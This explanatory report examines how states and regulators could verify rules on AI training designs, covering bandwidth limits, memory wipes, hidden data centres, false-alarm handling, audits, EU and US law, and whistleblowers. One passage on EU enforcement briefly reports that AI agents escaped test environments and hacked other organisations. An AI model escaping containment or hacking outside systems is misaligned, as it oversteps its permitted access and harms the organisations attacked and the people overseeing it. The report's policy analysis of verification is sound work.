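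Answering a user fits easily within such limits, since even a million-token prompt takes up only about two megabytes. A training step needs the latest weights and the optimiser's state, which change at every step and so aren't in the frozen copy. For a model like Kimi K3, one of the scheme's authors estimates that these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the size of that prompt. The developer could instead try to rebuild the trained model from the start within a single task, but for a run on a trillion tokens, that would exceed the limits on input and computation by a factor of about a million.

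Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass the test, even with an algorithm designed to beat it. The argument relies on very large gaps, so it doesn't need precise measurements. It is weaker for brief fine-tuning of a small model, where the gaps shrink. The test would also reject permitted training, so a regulator could use it in data centres that only serve models and confine declared training to others with stricter monitoring.

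### Bandwidth limits and memory wipes

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, uses simpler restrictions for the same purpose. Under this plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and many data centres are allowed to run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors remove the fast network that connects racks of chips, limit traffic on the remaining network, and regularly wipe the chips' memory. Taps and replay add a further check.

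A bandwidth limit works because copies of a model exchange gradients during training, while copies that serve users have little to send one another. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, a single gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training might need to send one every ten seconds.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two machines with two Nvidia chips each:

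| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB per second |
| Training that synchronises every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kB per second |

One proposed limit on traffic is 1 megabyte per second. Infrequent synchronisation cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still far above the limit. Loading a model also exceeds it, so the verifier would have to make an exception for approved weights.

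Their monitor was ordinary software running on the prover's own machines, and they call it trivially spoofable. A treaty would need separate devices on the cables. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, which may be the more serious gap, because reinforcement learning mostly resembles inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that today's prototypes would hardly slow such training, especially if the developer had a small hidden site to update the weights.

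Memory wipes are meant to stop a forbidden model from building up on the chips between checks. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random locations. The chips can reply quickly only if they have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. Afterwards, the operator reloads an approved model.

The wipes have to be frequent. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending 3 gigabytes to a rack takes more than eight hours, so a wipe every few minutes would erase a new model long before it finished arriving. But in an initial test, the engineering company Amodo Design apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack, and left some 110 terabytes of storage unwiped. A supporter of the plan thinks the time could fall to about 43 minutes if operators kept solid-state drives outside the racks.

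*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that at least one of three measures would have to work before such restrictions could be expected to slow training substantially:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computation or memory;
- wiping memory every few minutes;
- replaying outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden information.

At the time of writing, nobody had shown a prototype that met any of these thresholds. A later note in the same analysis calls them feasible at short notice, and names memory accounting and precise replay as the most workable. Any of the three would probably delay developers by at least a year while they looked for new algorithms. That estimate assumes AI doesn't greatly speed up the search, which becomes less safe to assume as AI takes over more of the research.

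Like power sensors, bandwidth limits and wipes can't tell a permitted design from a forbidden one.

### Sites the verifier doesn't know about

None of these measures apply to a data centre that the verifier hasn't found. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The last column of this table uses the same chip speed as the accounting example:

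| Site, in chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100 | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to match the first stage of DeepSeek-V4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 28 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 9 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nearly 8 years |

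Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them. In the study behind that figure, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state conceals its sites, even those with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. By the table's estimate, though, a site just large enough for satellites to find could train a model like DeepSeek-V4 in about a month.

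Inspectors could keep a registry of AI chips, recording each new chip at the factory and following it to a monitored data centre. The small number of suppliers would make this easier. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the registry worked, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

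That first search would be difficult. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know where it is, since Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

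Location checks could help keep the registry accurate. In the most promising version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip is at most 500 kilometres away if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads on smuggled chips. It also finds significant shortcomings and recommends following up leads with physical inspections. A chip that stops answering might be broken, in storage or in a hidden data centre, and the timing test can't show which.

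Intelligence agencies would have to search for the rest. IFP recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor computing that don't depend on another country's cooperation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports a median error of 15% in intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads. According to the same analysis, chips should be easier to count than missiles, but it would still be hard to tell whether China had diverted 5% of its computing to secret sites. Worldwide, 5% would be about a million chips, close to the number that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

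Plan A is more optimistic. At the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, only 0.1% of the world's computing escapes monitoring. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2029, out of 200 million worldwide. It falls far behind because it has so little computing. But a rule about designs might need to prevent even one forbidden model of any useful size, and 500,000 chips could train one many times larger than DeepSeek-V4. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

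A large site is still hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Repairs would be much easier in mines and excavated caverns. The study finds no single method that would rule out an underwater site, and recommends combining satellite images of construction, supply-chain records and acoustic sensors. Large sites also need builders and engineers, any of whom might reveal the site's existence.

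### Deterrence and false alarms

A verifier may not need to make cheating impossible. A state that breaks a treaty in secret wants to stay hidden, and it fails if any one of the checks exposes it. Cankaya's overview borrows this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who call such a cheater a "covert adversary". The cheater is deterred when:

```
chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating
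```

If the loss from being caught is twice the gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter cheating. Five independent methods that each have a 20% chance of finding the run would together have a 67% chance, so imperfect taps, accounts, satellites and registries can be worth combining.

The inequality can fail if the gain is very large. A state that expected a forbidden model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept almost any penalty, especially if it thought it could finish the model before anyone responded. Detection therefore has to come early enough for other states to act.

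Critics of the argument also object that an alarm deters nobody if the verifier can't tell what it means. Faulty chips and bugs in the auditing software can both look like cheating. If honest operators regularly set off alarms, inspectors may learn to dismiss them, including the real ones. AI inspectors that judge whether code or data break the rule would probably add many more false alarms than comparing hashes would.

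Suppose 100 data centres each produce 12 false alarms a year, and five of them are used to cheat and also produce one real alarm each. Only five of the 1,205 alarms, or 0.4%, would be real. A government that accused its rival after each alarm would almost always be wrong. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

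It proposes that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate alarms. They would first test the system on honest work to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them, and set a limit on how many faults a prover may have before it comes under suspicion. An alarm would then lead to a series of steps, each requiring the prover to disclose more, until the two sides establish whether the cause was a technical error or deliberate cheating. Early steps might include repeating the calculation on another machine and opening the neighbouring records, and later ones might include sending inspectors to the site.

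Suppose each step clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones:

| Stage | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before investigation | 1,200 | 5 | 0.4% |
| After one step | 12 | 4.5 | 27% |
| After two steps | 0.12 | 4.05 | 97% |

Two good steps would be enough to turn a nearly worthless alarm into strong evidence, but only if they are independent. If the same software bug misleads both, the second adds little. The procedure also doesn't exist yet, since Cankaya's draft requires one but leaves its design for later. The steps will be easiest to write for checks with an exact answer, such as whether a replayed output matches its hash, and hardest for hidden sites, where the alarm may come from a warm building or a missing chip and the prover can refuse access.

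## What do inspectors, insiders and legal duties add?

Inspectors who follow up an alarm can compare records that different people made for different purposes, and ask those people to explain any mismatches. This takes no new hardware, so a regulator could start soon. It could also help check clauses C and D of the example rule, which cover things that leave little trace in a finished model. But the developer holds most of the records, and the law gives outsiders only limited rights to see them.

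### Looking for contradictions

An audit of a training run could work much like a financial audit. The auditor starts from the declaration, works out which other records should exist if it is true, and asks for them. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model from random weights, with next-token loss, on 16,000 chips for 69 days. The auditor could compare:

- the repository history, which lists each change to the code with its author and date;
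- the records of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs;
- the experiment logs, which show the loss, rewards and settings over time;
- the checkpoints, with their sizes and dates;
- bills for chips, electricity, cloud computing, data and other companies' models;
- interviews with the people who did the work.

The declared run should take 26.5 million chip-hours (16,000 chips × 24 hours × 69 days). If the scheduler recorded 29.1 million for the project, the auditor would look for the other 2.6 million. They might have gone to a job that ran on 2,000 chips for 54 days and left no experiment log. The repository might also show that an engineer added a new reward function the day before the job began. The job could still have been a failed experiment, but the auditor can now ask the engineer specifically about it, and separately ask whoever approved the chips.

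One log is sometimes enough to raise doubts. A language model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens its first loss should be about ln 32,000, or 10.4. If the log starts at 2.5, the developer probably began with trained weights, or someone removed the beginning of the log.

Bills are most useful for clause E. The synthetic-data project described in the first section did not count its calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro in its chip-hours, but an auditor might have found them in its accounts. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether an organisation's claims make sense given its goals. For example, it would be suspicious if a major AI company said it had spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. They also suggest inspecting buildings during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear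 sites to check for hidden rooms and pipes.

### How many people a false record needs

Some of these records are much easier to falsify than others:

| Record | Who could falsify it | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment log | One engineer | Checkpoints that don't fit the log |
| Repository history | A few administrators | Copies on colleagues' computers, or a hash published earlier |
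| Checkpoints | A small team of specialists | Re-running parts of the training |
| Scheduler records | The people who run the cluster | Power measurements and other teams' records |
| Bills | Finance staff, with help from suppliers | The suppliers' own accounts |
| Interviews | Everyone the auditor might choose | Inconsistent answers |

Git, the most widely used system for recording code changes, stores the hash of the previous entry in each new one, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. A few administrators could still rewrite the whole history with false dates, but colleagues who had already copied the repository would have the original.

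Larger deceptions involve more people. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, a false declaration about a known run would involve researchers who worked on it, officials who ordered or coordinated the deception, and specialists who defeated any technical checks. A secret data centre would add builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Tampering with a chip's design would also be hard to keep secret, because such changes normally need several layers of approval and leave a paper trail, according to an interviewee with chip manufacturing experience.

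One engineer might be able to violate clause D alone by changing the line of code that decides what a grader reads, and colleagues might use that code for months without noticing. An accidental violation, such as Anthropic's, needs no accomplices, and staff who didn't know about it would deny it in good faith.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe each model's architecture and training method, though it doesn't restrict either. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that developers must keep technical documentation up to date, including an account of the training and testing process. Annex XI of the act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists the minimum contents. These include the architecture, the number of parameters and information about how the developer built the model, such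 as the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A voluntary code of practice provides a standard form for this information.

A developer could probably meet these duties with a fairly general description. "A decoder-only transformer, pre-trained on next-token prediction and then trained by reinforcement learning" would address clauses A and C but would leave out whether a grader ever read the reasoning text.

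The developer must, on request, give the documentation to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version. The European Commission's *Annex 12* requires this version to include the architecture, the number of parameters and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

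Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, under the provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. If the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. To do so, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

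Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

With the source code and weights, an evaluator could read most of the architecture and check clauses A and B for the code supplied. The regulation's examples of access don't include training logs or reward records, which the evaluator would need for clauses C and D. The list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission could try to get a training transcript through its power to demand information. But it would have to show that it needed the transcript to assess compliance with the AI Act, which contains no rule on permitted designs. It might be able to show this if it suspected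 that a developer's documentation was false.

There is no public sign that the Commission has used these powers to check a claim about architecture or training. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the rules' first enforcement test. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

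Legal experts have questioned whether the act covers those incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. A similar argument might exempt the unreleased models that clause E is meant to cover.

### Commitments and laws in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it calls for independent audits, a board-level committee to review progress, and internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later.

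The auditors could be valuable if the companies let them compare records as described above. But Duball's account of the accord mentions no duty to disclose an architecture or training method. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, and the deadline for hiring them comes before the standards for the controls.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own risk practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the act also empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim about risks and safeguards. The act doesn't require companies to publish their training records, but it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act, and their reports could expose a false claim about training.

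All of these arrangements begin with the developer's own account:

| Arrangement | What the developer supplies | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A description of the architecture and training | The Commission, which can demand more information and access to the model |
| EU code of practice | The same information on a standard form | The Commission, under the act |
| White House accord | Reports on its internal controls | An auditor the company hires |
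| California's SB 53 | Its risk practices and the evidence for them | State bodies |

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Insiders can reveal what a developer leaves out. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They consider these three unusually quick to set up but can't say how reliable they would be.

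Insiders may expose a violation because many people work on a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If everyone who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one person does is 94% for 287 people but under 10% for ten. In practice, people don't decide independently, because a developer can choose loyal staff and one arrest can frighten everyone else.

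Financial regulators have shown that rewarding whistleblowers can produce useful reports. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million. Since each award is 10–30% of the resulting fines, Baker and colleagues infer that the reports contributed to at least roughly $2 billion in fines. They suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report, because rewards may also encourage false accusations.

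A treaty would need a safer way for employees to report. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is on camera. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the prover to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length didn't reveal who had made a report.

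During a visit, the employee could check the part of the declaration that concerns their own work. The prover would load it onto a computer, and representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing the screen. An engineer who had written the reward code could notice if the declared version was different. The verifier would take away only a hash, to confirm that the prover had submitted the same declaration elsewhere. This would let an employee expose a false declaration without having known about any plot.

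Interviewers ask several people about the same events and look for answers that conflict, so interviews don't depend on anyone's willingness to report a violation. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

All of this is much harder in a state that punishes disclosure. The prover might send impostors or coach its employees. To detect impostors, the verifier could check interviewees' names against published papers and test whether they know what their jobs require. It could also offer asylum, though an employee might still fear for relatives at home. The state could share the secret with only a few vetted people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues doubt that incentives would reliably overcome a serious effort to keep the secret this way.

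Automation makes such secrecy easier. AI models already write most of the leading developers' code, so a forbidden run may need fewer engineers than appear on the contributor lists. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training these models to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheater would have to remove that behaviour or use a model without it, and the people who arranged this could become whistleblowers.

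Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the prover's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries may be unable to check an agency's evidence. Harack and colleagues add that these methods can show a state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but don't reliably reveal the details of its computing. An agency without a source inside might find a secret data centre and still not know what loss function its chips were using.

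### What could the United States and China verify?

In November 2026, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the non-profit Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw lessons from past cooperation and ask how the US and China could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Audits and interviews seem to fit the first, zero-knowledge proofs the second, and monitoring of chips or data centres the third. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

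Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared international project and, subject to political limits, agreements to share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks. They think rules about the computations inside data centres, which would include a rule on permitted designs, won't be verifiable until states build the hardware described earlier.

Arms control offers some encouragement. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support similar technology for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

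Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents and are often in buildings full of unrelated trade secrets. This difference is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. AI training is more like the fermenter, because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden designs. To tell them apart, an inspector may need to see the code that the developer most wants to protect.

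### The case against intrusive inspection

An inspector who reads a developer's reward code may remember how it works, even without copying a file. If the inspector comes from a rival state, the audit could give that state the methods it most wants. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest restricting inspectors and interviewers to narrow questions agreed in advance. Inspectors could also be limited to reporting whether the run complied. In the strictest version, volunteers would work in physical isolation so that they couldn't pass on anything else.

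Software could replace some inspectors. A fixed program can run the same test on every developer's records and release only the result, but its programmers have to foresee every way a developer might cheat. An AI auditor can follow up unexpected findings, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be reliable enough for this work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a developer might still fool them.

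Another reply is that developers overestimate how much they would lose. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. This is a good argument for disclosing broad facts about an architecture, but a much weaker one for disclosing the details of a company's reward code, which an auditor would need for clause D.

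The EU relies mainly on legal safeguards. The Commission's outside experts must keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission considers any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record its access. This stops the developer from learning how the Commission tests its model, but could make it harder to find out whether an evaluator took something.

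How much time inspection takes depends largely on how far down the supply chain it goes. Four half-hour visits a year by each of GPT-4's 287 contributors would take 574 hours. The same schedule for a company with 100,000 employees, roughly the size of the chip manufacturer TSMC, would take 200,000 hours. Baker and colleagues would mainly limit visits to the employees most likely to know about a violation, though this would miss some potential witnesses.

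Inspection could also concentrate power. A body that could examine every frontier developer might learn more about their methods than any single developer knows, and a government that controlled it could favour some companies or punish others. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Provers may also trust an international body more than a rival state, but one would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

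Baker and colleagues' restriction to large-scale computing would also spare smaller developers and reduce how much information inspectors collect, but it leaves the gap under clause D described in the first section.
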